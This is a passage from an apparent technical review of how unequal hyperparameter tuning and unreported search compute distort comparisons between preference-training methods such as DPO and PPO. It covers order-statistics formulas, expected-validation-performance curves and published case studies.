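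The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) puts the model's official training at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price. DeepSeek says this excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which remove or change one component to see what it contributes. Post-training, which includes SFT and reinforcement learning, took only about 5,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek could have repeated post-training 500 times in earlier experiments, for less than the cost of pretraining, without changing the published total.

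Both sets of figures are mainly about pretraining, where a full-size run usually takes too much compute to repeat many times. A preference training run takes much less, so the search can use many times as much compute as the final run, as the count for *Pre-DPO* suggests. Morrison and colleagues' ratio of one half is therefore a poor guide to how much compute an RLHF paper leaves out.

### Cheaper searches and where they fail

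Random sampling is the simplest alternative to a grid. If a researcher draws n configurations at random, the chance that at least one falls within the best fraction p of the search range is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A random search that tries 15 configurations has a 54% chance of including at least one from the best 5% of the search range, and one that tries 60 has a 95% chance, however many hyperparameters are being tuned. But the best 5% of a badly chosen range may still be poor. The researcher also has to recognise the good configuration, which is difficult if results vary as much between seeds as between configurations.

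A group can also stop weak runs early. For example, it could train 16 configurations for an eighth of the full length and keep the best eight. It would continue those eight to a quarter of the full length, the best four to half, and the best two to the end. This takes as much compute as five full runs instead of 16.

Early stopping works only if configurations rank about the same early in training as they do at the end, and in RLHF they often may not. Gan and colleagues' web agent did well early in training but later deteriorated, so a short search would have kept its configuration. In DPO, β makes little difference until the margins have grown, so short runs with different values of β look alike.

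The learning-rate schedule can also affect how well a short run predicts a long one. Dutulescu and colleagues raised the rate over the first tenth of the run, then lowered it steadily. If they had stopped after an eighth of the run, most of the training would have been warm-up, and the model would have missed nearly all of the decline in the rate. Khorasani and colleagues kept the rate constant after 20 warm-up updates, so a short run with their schedule is the same as the beginning of a long one.

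A group can also search on a small model and transfer the settings to a large one. At the same number of training tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model needs roughly an eighth of the compute of an 8-billion-parameter one. Khorasani and colleagues trained the same set of methods at both sizes and compared each with a DPO model of the same size, using a reward model as judge. These are the win rates on their larger evaluation set of 800 prompts:

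| Method | Win rate against DPO, 1 billion parameters | Win rate against DPO, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SPO-basic | 43.3% | 54.2% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| UNM-DPO-AO | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| β-DPO | 24.5% | 8.7% |

SPO-basic is another method without a reference model, β-DPO adjusts β for each batch, and UNM-DPO-AO is one version of the team's own method. A group that made its decisions at 1 billion parameters would have dropped SPO-basic and preferred UNM-DPO-AO to SimPO. At 8 billion parameters, SPO-basic beat DPO, and SimPO beat UNM-DPO-AO. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance may account for some of the changes.

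Settings can fail to transfer even between models of the same size. In Pan and colleagues' search, the best β for DPO was 0.005 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model they had fine-tuned and 0.05 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. The preference data also differed, because the team generated new responses for Meta's version. The tenfold difference may therefore come from the model, the data or both.

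Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied what training on rejected responses contributes to methods such as DPO and PPO. They used DPO with a β of 0.1 on three models, and their learning rates span a factor of 100:

| Model | Parameters | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 32 | 5×10⁻⁷ |
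| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 512 | 5×10⁻⁵ |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 256 | 1×10⁻⁵ |

Larger batches usually allow higher learning rates, which probably explains part of this range, and the values the team used may not be the best ones. But the rate doesn't rise or fall consistently with model size, so a researcher could not have predicted the Llama value from the other two using size alone. Small models can still help rule out settings that fail badly, but choosing between the remaining candidates takes at least a few full-size runs.

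### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist. In it, they state whether their paper specifies its training details, including the hyperparameters and how they chose them. Another item covers the computing resources used for each experiment. Under the guidance for that item, authors should disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the reported experiments, for example on preliminary or failed experiments.

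These items cover much of the cost formula, but authors can satisfy them without giving a tuning budget for each method. They can answer the item on how they chose hyperparameters with "We used the settings from the original papers" and the item on unreported runs with "The full project required more compute." A reader still wouldn't know whether the new method had 50 trials and the baseline had only one.

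Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, checked a random sample of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018, a language-processing conference. About three-quarters gave at least some information about the best hyperparameters, but no more than a tenth detailed the search or how the hyperparameters affected performance. The sample predates RLHF for instruction-following models and the NeurIPS checklist, so it cannot show how well current papers comply.

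### What recent papers report

Dutulescu and colleagues took most of their baseline settings from published recipes and official code. Their appendix lists the values for each method and explains the exceptions. For DPO they had a good source, because the OLMo 3 developers had designed their recipe for the same starting model and nearly the same data. With SimPO, the model did not learn at the learning rate in the official code, so they doubled the rate. They could correct this failure because it was obvious, but a copied setting that only lowered SimPO's score by two points would have been much harder to notice.

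Their own β sweep shows how much a copied value can matter. The main comparison used a β of 0.1 for both DPO and GAW-PO, and GAW-PO averaged 41.99 across 11 benchmarks, 0.97 points more than DPO. Lowering β to 0.002 raised GAW-PO's average to 47.82, a gain about six times its reported advantage over DPO. DPO did best at a β of about 0.02, although the DPO runs in the sweep used a learning rate five times as high as the one in the main comparison.

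Khorasani and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on 500 prompts, compared versions of their method on a separate 400, and confirmed the results on a further 800. The version they selected at 8 billion parameters beat DPO in 68.0% of comparisons on the 400 prompts and 65.3% on the 800. SimPO fell by a similar amount, from 61.0% to 58.9%, so the drop may have occurred because the second set of prompts was less favourable to both methods, rather than because the first score was partly luck.

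They used one training seed throughout. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the evaluation prompts, so they reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs. They state that they inherited the baseline settings from earlier development or the literature and did not retune them exhaustively. At 8 billion parameters, β-DPO lost to plain DPO on more than 90% of prompts, and its responses were over twice as long. A bad configuration could plausibly explain a gap that large.

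Wang and colleagues chose hyperparameters and checkpoints on held-out validation data, then reported the mean and standard deviation over three training seeds. This addresses two sources of error that a single run scored on the test set would hide. Their appendix gives the final settings for each model, which a reader needs to repeat the runs. To judge whether the search was adequate, a reader also needs the ranges searched and the number of trials. Because Pan and colleagues published their ranges, readers can see that many of their best learning rates were at the upper limit.

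*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) trains no reinforcement-learning baselines. Its method leaves the main model unchanged and learns a program that calls it and several smaller models. The paper compares this method with models that other groups had already trained and released. Bhat explains that nobody can accuse him of undertraining a baseline whose data, settings and stopping point he did not choose.

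The compute used to train those models indicates how much equivalent baselines would have needed. One of them, DeepCoder-14B, took about two and a half weeks to train on 32 H100s, or roughly 13,000 GPU-hours. A 15-run search at that scale would take about 200,000 GPU-hours.

Using released models protects against a deliberately weak baseline, but it makes the cause of any difference harder to identify, because the released models differ from Bhat's system in starting model, training data and size as well as training method. He acknowledges that in his comparison with DeepCoder, his system has the advantage in parameters and DeepCoder has the advantage in data. He also points out that repeated evaluations of a released model measure only the variation in its answers, not how much the result would have changed if its developers had trained it again with another seed.

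### Why the search goes unreported

The compute required is the best-documented reason for keeping a search small. Pan and colleagues say they chose two stages for efficiency as well as fairness, and the figures support the efficiency claim. Giving each of the eight methods in *GAW-PO* a 15-run search would have taken about 4,800 GPU-hours, compared with 320 for one run of each. Limited compute may also explain why some groups use a single seed, but that is conjecture unless they say so.

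Pan and colleagues described their search in a short paragraph in an appendix. The expense of a search doesn't explain why researchers leave out one they have already run, and lack of space is a weak explanation, at least where a conference allows appendices. Khorasani and colleagues had room in their appendix for the random seeds that selected their evaluation prompts.

Poor record-keeping is a more likely cause. Trial runs often span months, several people and changing versions of the code. A group that did not log them from the start may be unable to reconstruct the number. This is an inference from how such projects usually work, and none of these papers gives it as a reason.

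Incentives probably matter too. A paper proposing a new method is easier to publish if the method wins by a clear margin. Each additional baseline run costs money and can only reduce that margin or leave it unchanged. Reporting the search also gives reviewers something to criticise, such as a narrow range. These incentives can affect the literature without anyone acting dishonestly, because researchers naturally keep working on their own method when it performs badly but have less reason to investigate a baseline that does.

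For companies, commercial secrecy is another plausible reason. A record of failed experiments would save competitors from repeating them, and competitors could infer something about a company's resources from the total compute. DeepSeek states that it excluded earlier experiments but doesn't say why. Secrecy is a poor explanation for academic groups such as Pan's, which released its code and data.

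## How does unequal tuning make a method look better than it is?

If two methods are equally good, the one with more tuning trials will usually get the higher reported score. The size of its lead depends on the number of configurations tried for each method and how widely scores vary between configurations.

### The best of many trials

Suppose that randomly chosen configurations of two methods have the same average score and the same normal, or bell-shaped, spread around it, with a standard deviation of s. A group tries n configurations of one method and reports the best. The expected result is the average plus e_n × s, where

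$$e_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

φ(x) is the density of the standard normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a score falls below x. Any of the n scores can be the highest, which explains the factor n, and the other n − 1 must all fall below it, which explains the power. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general form of this integral, for a score of any rank. A computer can evaluate it easily: e₅ is 1.16 and e₂₀ is 1.87.

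The table shows what happens when a group gives its own method 20 trials and s is 2 points.

| Trials for the baseline | Baseline's expected best, in units of s above average | Expected lead of the method with 20 trials | Chance that the method with 20 trials wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.7 points | 95% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.0 points | 87% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.4 points | 80% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.7 points | 67% |
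| 20 | 1.87 | 0 | 50% |

The last column holds for any continuous distribution, not only the normal one. If one method gets 20 trials and the other gets five, each of the 25 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the method with 20 trials has a 20 in 25 chance of producing it.

The first few baseline trials matter most. Raising the baseline from one trial to five removes more than half of the false lead, while going from 10 to 20 removes only 0.7 points. Unequal tuning can also hide a real disadvantage. If a method gets 20 trials and the baseline gets five, the method would have an expected lead of 0.4 points even if it were one point worse on average.

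A spread of 2 points is plausible for preference training, because changing β alone moved GAW-PO's benchmark average by almost six points. But real scores rarely follow a normal curve. Failed runs produce a long tail of low scores, and good configurations tend to score close to a ceiling. Extra trials gain less near the ceiling than in the table, but a baseline with a single trial may land in the tail and lose by far more.

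### Real differences and luck

A configuration with a better learning rate trains a better model, and its advantage would recur with new test prompts and new seeds. If all the differences in score between configurations are of this kind, the best configuration's score is accurate. The comparison is still unfair, because nobody looked for an equally good configuration of the other method.

Part of the spread is always luck, however. Let s_q be the standard deviation of true quality between configurations and s_ε that of the random error in each score. If the two are independent and normal, s² = s_q² + s_ε², and the best of n scores divides on average into

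$$e_n s=\underbrace{e_n\,\frac{s_q^2}{s}}_{\text{real}}+\underbrace{e_n\,\frac{s_\epsilon^2}{s}}_{\text{luck}}$$

If half of the variance is luck and s is again 2 points, the expected lead of the best of 20 trials over a single trial is about 1.9 points of real quality plus 1.9 points of luck. Retraining the winner with new seeds and scoring it on new prompts would remove the luck. The 1.9 points of real quality would remain even though the two methods are equally good, so clean test data cannot correct for unequal tuning.

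The error on a common benchmark is easy to estimate. If every judgement on *AlpacaEval* is a plain win or loss, a win rate of 25% on its 805 instructions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.25\times0.75/805}\approx0.015$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. Judgements that award part of a win make it smaller. If a group scored 20 equally good configurations with independent errors of 1.5 points, the best would look 2.8 points better than it was. In practice, all the configurations answer the same instructions, so they share some of the error. An easy set of prompts raises every score and gives no configuration an advantage, which makes the inflation somewhat smaller. The competition tests common in research on reasoning have far fewer questions and correspondingly larger errors.

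Unlike an advantage that comes from lucky prompts, one that comes from a lucky seed will persist on new prompts, because the model really is better than others trained with the same configuration. But another group that uses the published configuration with a different seed should not expect to get an equally good model. Testing on new prompts cannot detect this problem, so the training has to be repeated with different seeds.

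*On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018) describes a search of 100 random configurations for models that generate text. The best result usually came from a lucky seed, so the researchers retrained the winning configuration seven times and reported the mean and standard deviation. For the image generators in *Mind the (optimality) Gap* (2023), the researchers trained every configuration with five seeds before choosing one. Averaging the five scores shrinks the seed noise in each comparison by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, but the search takes five times as much compute. Retraining only the winner takes less compute and gives an unbiased score for it, though the search may already have discarded a better configuration that had an unlucky seed.

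### Expected validation performance

A single best score doesn't show how many trials produced it. Dodge and colleagues, whose survey found few descriptions of searches in conference papers, proposed instead reporting a curve of the expected best validation score against the number of trials. Researchers can compute this curve from the scores of a search they have already run, with no further training.

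The best of n scores is at most v only if all n are at most v. In a random search the configurations are independent, so this has probability F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the probability that one configuration scores at most v. To estimate F, sort the B observed scores from v₁, the lowest, to v_B, the highest. A fraction j/B of them are no higher than v_j. The best of n therefore equals v_j with an estimated probability of (j/B)ⁿ − ((j−1)/B)ⁿ, and the expected best is

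$$\hat v(n)=\sum_{j=1}^{B}v_j\left[\left(\frac{j}{B}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{j-1}{B}\right)^{n}\right]$$

This formula treats the n trials as draws with replacement, so it allows the same score to come up twice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that it gives too low a result on average for any n above 1, unless the scores don't vary. Their corrected version averages the maximum over every possible set of n different scores:

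$$\hat u(n)=\sum_{j=1}^{B}v_j\,\binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{B}{n}$$

In an invented example, a steady method scores 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 in five random trials, and a sensitive method scores 40, 48, 55, 61 and 65.

| Trials n | Steady, original formula | Sensitive, original formula | Steady, corrected | Sensitive, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 53.8 |
| 2 | 60.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 60.1 |
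| 3 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 62.8 |
| 4 | 61.4 | 62.4 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 62.0 | 65.0 |

By the corrected formula, the steady method is better with one or two trials, and the sensitive method is better with three or more. A paper that compared five trials of the sensitive method with one trial of the steady method would report an expected lead of 5 points for the sensitive method. With five trials each, that lead is 3 points, and with two trials each, the steady method leads by 0.9 points.

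At three trials, the two formulas lead to different winners. Tang and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation based on real results for document classifiers. With 25 observed scores, the original formula ranked a simple network above a recurrent one at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the recurrent network was actually better.

Curves from real searches cross too. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of a convolutional neural network and logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on classifying film-review sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten trials, and the network was better after that. Their best accuracies were close, at 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the network. Comparing them by number of trials also favored the network, since one of its runs took 39 seconds on a graphics processor,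 while a run of logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Dodge and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how much tuning it would take to reach a published result. The paper that introduced SciTail, a test of whether one sentence implies another, had concluded that its own model, DGEM, beat three others. They ran random searches for all four models and recorded how many trials each needed for its expected best score to reach the published one. The simplest baseline, which measures word overlap, needed two trials, and DGEM needed 20. With larger budgets, all four did substantially better than their published scores, and the leading model changed with the budget. These estimates depend on the ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose to search, because the original paper did not report its own.

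The curves assume random search, so they don't describe a researcher who adjusts settings by hand after seeing each result. They also become unreliable near the end of the search, where they depend on the few highest scores. Tang and colleagues tested 95% confidence intervals made with the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the observed scores. With 50 observed scores and a budget of 20 trials, the intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, later developed confidence bands that contain the whole true curve exactly as often as stated, whatever the distribution of scores.

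### Three precedents from 2017

Before RLHF became common, three groups tested how much tuning contributed to published progress in other parts of machine learning.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, with two newer designs that had beaten it. One was the recurrent highway network (RHN). The other, NAS, was the product of an automated search over thousands of designs. The team gave all three the same number of parameters and the same automatic tuner, which needed thousands of evaluations to converge. Their measure was perplexity, roughly the number of words between which a model is undecided at each step, so lower is better. These are the test results on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text:

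| Design | Earlier published result | After tuning, with 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million parameters) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million parameters) | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest of the three designs, went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues thought the RHN improved so little because its inventors had already tuned it extensively, as nearly always happens, they said, when people develop a model. They could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs. They had also changed the LSTM's design and regularisation, so tuning its settings doesn't explain the whole gain. But a parallel project reached a perplexity of 57.3 with an LSTM of the same size. On a third dataset, where models predict text one character at a time, the three designs performed almost equally well.

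They also retrained the winning configurations with new seeds to check how much of the result was luck. The selected runs were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. If the configurations had differed only by noise, the best of 1,500 trials (about the number the tuner ran for one LSTM) would have been more than three standard deviations better, so most of the improvement from tuning was real.

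Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. For each of seven GAN variants, they tried 100 random hyperparameter configurations on each of four image datasets, then retrained the best configuration with 50 random seeds. Most variants could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and over a wide range of scores, a "bad" variant with a large tuning budget beat a "good" one with a small budget. They found no evidence that any variant consistently beat a version from the original 2014 GAN paper.

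Equal tuning removed the impression of steady progress, but their table of results still shows real differences that depended on the data. A variant called WGAN had a better average than the 2014 version on all four datasets, although the difference was negligible on one. Another variant, WGAN GP, scored 30.0 on a dataset of celebrity faces, against 55.0 for the 2014 version, on a scale where lower is better. On handwritten digits it was much worse, at 20.3 against 6.8.

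In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) examined algorithms that control simulated robots, including PPO and its predecessor TRPO, which explicitly limits each update. They trained TRPO ten times on a running robot, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will look lopsided by chance, so the result shows that two five-seed averages can differ this much, but not how often they do. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

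Some of those papers also reported only the best of several runs. If scores are normally distributed, averaging only the best five of ten runs raises the expected score by 0.74 standard deviations.

Their baseline results were just as troubling. With the same hyperparameters, three public implementations of TRPO earned average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running robot. With other settings unchanged, PPO earned 2,201 with a small network and −1,180 with a larger one. Each update moved the policy much further with the larger network, so the learning rate or clip range probably needed adjusting. A researcher could have truthfully reported any of these scores as the baseline.

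### When the old method's good settings are already known

Authors can argue, with some justification, that they tune a new method more only because nobody knows its good settings yet, while others have already tuned the old one. If a published configuration of the old method is 1.87 standard deviations better than a random one, it is as good as the result of a new 20-trial search, so running it once is fair. Dodge and colleagues accept that past experience with a popular model often can't be measured, and that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair.

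The objection fails if the old settings do not suit the new experiment. Melis and colleagues tested this by using their best LSTM settings from Penn Treebank on Wikitext-2, another collection of English text about twice the size. The larger LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with the copied settings and 65.9 after tuning on the new data. The RHN and NAS, both tuned on Wikitext-2, scored 75.6 and 69.8, so the best of the three designs would have finished last with copied settings. Lucic and colleagues also concluded that the recommended settings for GANs were not enough and that each variant needed its own search. Published RLHF settings have failed in the same way, as DeepSeekMath's KL coefficient did on Lian's smaller model.

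The new method also benefits from past tuning experience. A variant of DPO can start from the published learning rate and batch size for DPO, and the trials run while developing the variant then add to that experience.

Known settings can be part of a fair search. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) simulated a practitioner with a fixed number of runs, who first tries good settings from recent publications and then uses the remaining runs to try new ones. This lets an established method benefit from its earlier tuning and still adapt to new data. If its published settings are the best available, none of the extra trials will beat them.

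Unequal tuning budgets are most misleading when the new method has the larger one, because its win could then come from the method, the budget or both. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method wins with the smaller budget, tuning it more cannot reverse the result. A new method that beats a more heavily tuned baseline has therefore passed a harder test than an equal comparison.

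## Was PPO worse than DPO, or badly tuned?

When DPO appeared in 2023, PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF. The DPO paper reported that DPO, with almost no tuning, matched or beat PPO. PPO may be the worse algorithm, or the PPO runs in that comparison may have been poorly tuned. Several groups have since tried to find out which, and their answers depend on the task and on how much each method was tuned.

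### How the DPO paper ran PPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared the two algorithms on three tasks and handled PPO differently in each.

In the first experiment, GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive text. The team took an off-the-shelf PPO implementation, normalised its rewards and tuned its hyperparameters further. They trained PPO with four KL targets and DPO with four values of β, then plotted each model's reward against its KL divergence. DPO earned more reward at the same divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. Because PPO had received extra tuning, poor tuning is unlikely to explain why it did worse. However, the model was small and the task was artificial.

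The second task was TL;DR summarisation, where DPO's win rate was 61% and PPO's was 57%. The gap widened when the same models summarised news articles, with DPO winning 36% and PPO 26%. A better PPO configuration could plausibly have closed the four-point gap on TL;DR. In the later reproduction by Huang and colleagues, the best PPO model won nearly 80% of comparisons, though with a different starting model and a different judge.

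The third task was dialogue, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset of about 170,000 conversations. The team downloaded a 6-billion-parameter PPO model instead of training their own, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat a pretrained model less than half its size with no preference training. That looks more like a failed run than a measure of what PPO can do. They used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO instead, reasoning that both optimise the same reward. DPO did about as well as this stand-in or better.

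These experiments support the claim that DPO is easy to use, because with little tuning it competed with the PPO models available to an academic group in 2023. They are much weaker evidence about how well PPO could have performed on summarisation or dialogue.

### The changes that made PPO win

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO models often led academic benchmarks while the most successful products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO.

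They first looked for a weakness in DPO itself. Suppose the reference model produces responses A and B half the time each and never produces C, and the only preference pair ranks A above B. If the trained policy gives A and B the probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\right)$$

This falls to zero whenever b does, so a policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimises the loss. PPO's objective rules that policy out, because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never produces. Xu and colleagues proved more generally that any policy PPO reaches by fully optimising a learned reward also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss could never result from PPO.

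The proof establishes which policies minimise the loss, but not which of them training finds. In practice, DPO training starts at the reference model and usually stops long before the loss reaches zero. The theorem therefore shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

The team then made three changes to a standard PPO implementation:

- They normalised the advantages, rescaling them within each batch to a standard size.
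- They raised the batch size from 64 responses to 512.
- They let the reference model slowly follow the policy, by making its weights a moving average of the policy's weights. The KL penalty then restrains sudden changes more than the total distance from the SFT model.

They tested these changes on HH dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and on two sets of programming problems, APPS and CodeContest, with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored the dialogue. For the programming problems, the table shows the share the model solved in at least one of 5 or 1,000 attempts. Each row adds one change to the row above it.

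| Model | HH dialogue, reward | APPS introductory problems, 5 attempts | CodeContest, 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

The changes hardly mattered on dialogue, where PPO scored 0.706 without them and DPO scored 0.611. On APPS, they reversed the result. Iterative DPO, which samples new responses from the model and builds preference pairs from them, solved 34.2% of the introductory problems. The original PPO solved 16 percentage points fewer, and the improved PPO solved 10 points more. A researcher who tested only the original PPO configuration would have concluded that PPO damages a programming model.

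Xu and colleagues credited the larger batch with the biggest benefit, but in their table, normalising the advantages made a larger difference on both of these programming measures. They added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend partly on the order.

The programming tasks used test cases instead of human feedback. PPO received a reward of 10 if an answer passed every test and 0 otherwise. The clearest evidence that PPO's settings can determine whether it beats DPO therefore comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rather than RLHF.

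The improved PPO beat DPO on every task, though not always by a convincing margin. On 100 HH prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 72 decided cases would occur about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO's response 45% of the time and DPO's 29%. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, 99.5% of PPO's responses were safe, against 95.8% of DPO's, and PPO's responses were also more helpful. PPO solved 22.4% of the CodeContest test problems, the SFT model 15.2% and DPO none.

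### How well did Xu and colleagues tune DPO?

Xu and colleagues' DPO model solved 15% of problems before training and none afterwards, when it produced meaningless fragments of code. The training run almost certainly failed. They used a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ for DPO and swept the batch size. In a separate test on HH, they tried β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and DPO's reward stayed between 0.597 and 0.611. In searches by Pan, Gorbatovski and their colleagues, the best β values were as low as 0.005 and 0.003, well below the range Xu and colleagues tried. Those searches used other models and data, but they give reason to doubt that 0.611 was the best DPO could do.

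In the SafeRLHF experiments, DPO gave safe responses 55.4% of the time when it started from a general instruction-following model. Fine-tuning that model on safe responses from the dataset before running DPO raised the figure to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, though this last step made the model less helpful. PPO reached 99.5% without any of these changes. DPO was therefore more sensitive to the starting model and the data, while PPO was more sensitive to the details of its algorithm.

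PPO was also more sensitive to β in the HH test. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 cut its reward from 0.718 to 0.629, while DPO's barely changed. Even the lower PPO score was above DPO's best. Together, the results are good evidence that a well-configured PPO can beat an ordinary DPO run, but the size of its lead over an equally well-tuned DPO remains uncertain.

### The algorithm's effect beside that of the data

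Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, asked how much the choice of algorithm matters compared with the other choices in preference training. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, built on Llama 2, with DPO and PPO on the same five preference datasets. The supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model they started from averaged 56.8 over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
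|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. Moving from the worst dataset to the best raised either algorithm's score by 6.3 points, about nine times as much. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the importance of the data, because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options, and there were five datasets but only two algorithms. Still, moving from the second-best dataset to the best raised the score by 2.6 points with DPO and 3.5 with PPO. Across all 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

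PPO's lead of 0.7 points averages larger differences that partly cancel out. PPO was better at coding by 2.9 points and at reasoning by 1.3, but worse on truthfulness by 2.5. It also led on safety by 2.3 points, but this came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO's safety score fell to 67.3 and PPO's only to 79.4. On the other four datasets, DPO was slightly safer on average. A group that tested only coding would have ranked PPO first, and one that tested only truthfulness would usually have ranked DPO first.

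PPO also involves choices that DPO does not. On UltraFeedback, a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO's average from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly by improving results on school maths problems. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on a wider mixture of data lowered it to 61.6. With that model and a broader set of training prompts, PPO scored 60.9, slightly below DPO.

The prompts mattered even more when the team repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same hyperparameters. DPO scored 64.1, and PPO scored 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. (The paper describes DPO as ahead on Llama 3, but its results table shows PPO ahead.) Changing only the prompts in the PPO run with the larger reward model cut its score to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. That drop of 6.9 points was about four times the run's original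 1.7-point lead over DPO.

### The case for something simpler than PPO

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued for keeping reinforcement learning but replacing PPO. Researchers designed PPO's safeguards for policies that start out nearly random, such as those of simulated robots, where one erratic update can ruin a run. After SFT, a language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates should be less erratic and the safeguards' drawbacks may outweigh their benefits.

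They proposed returning to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It treats the whole response as a single action and updates the policy in the direction

$$\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

where R is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, and b is the average reward so far in training. A response that scores above b becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely. REINFORCE needs neither a value function nor a clip range.

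A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k responses to each prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. A little algebra shows how close this is to GRPO:

$$r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j=\frac{k}{k-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Here r̄ is the average of all k scores. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the first an advantage of 1 and each of the others −0.33. GRPO gives them 1.73 and −0.58, which are in the same proportion.

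Ahmadian and colleagues supported their argument by varying λ and the clip in PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. When PPO calculates advantages, it uses the reward that the response actually received if λ = 1, and relies more on the value function's predictions at lower values. Training reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as they lowered λ to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Removing the clip made no meaningful difference, and across their experiments it had affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch.

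REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points of win rate across Llama and Pythia models on TL;DR and HH. RLOO beat both PPO and DPO in every combination of model and dataset.

The λ experiment also complicates the comparison because λ is a PPO hyperparameter, so a PPO baseline with a low λ would lose partly because of that setting. Xu and colleagues used λ = 1 for their improved PPO. With that value and clipping that rarely applies, PPO is close to REINFORCE with a learned baseline. Two papers can therefore both report results for "PPO" even though the algorithm in one is closer to REINFORCE than to the algorithm in the other.

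The results are good evidence that PPO's extra components are unnecessary on these tasks with models of about this size. They do not show that those components hurt performance when well tuned. PPO's deficit ranged from 3 to 20 points, which suggests that it depended heavily on the setup.

### Seventeen algorithms with equal sweeps

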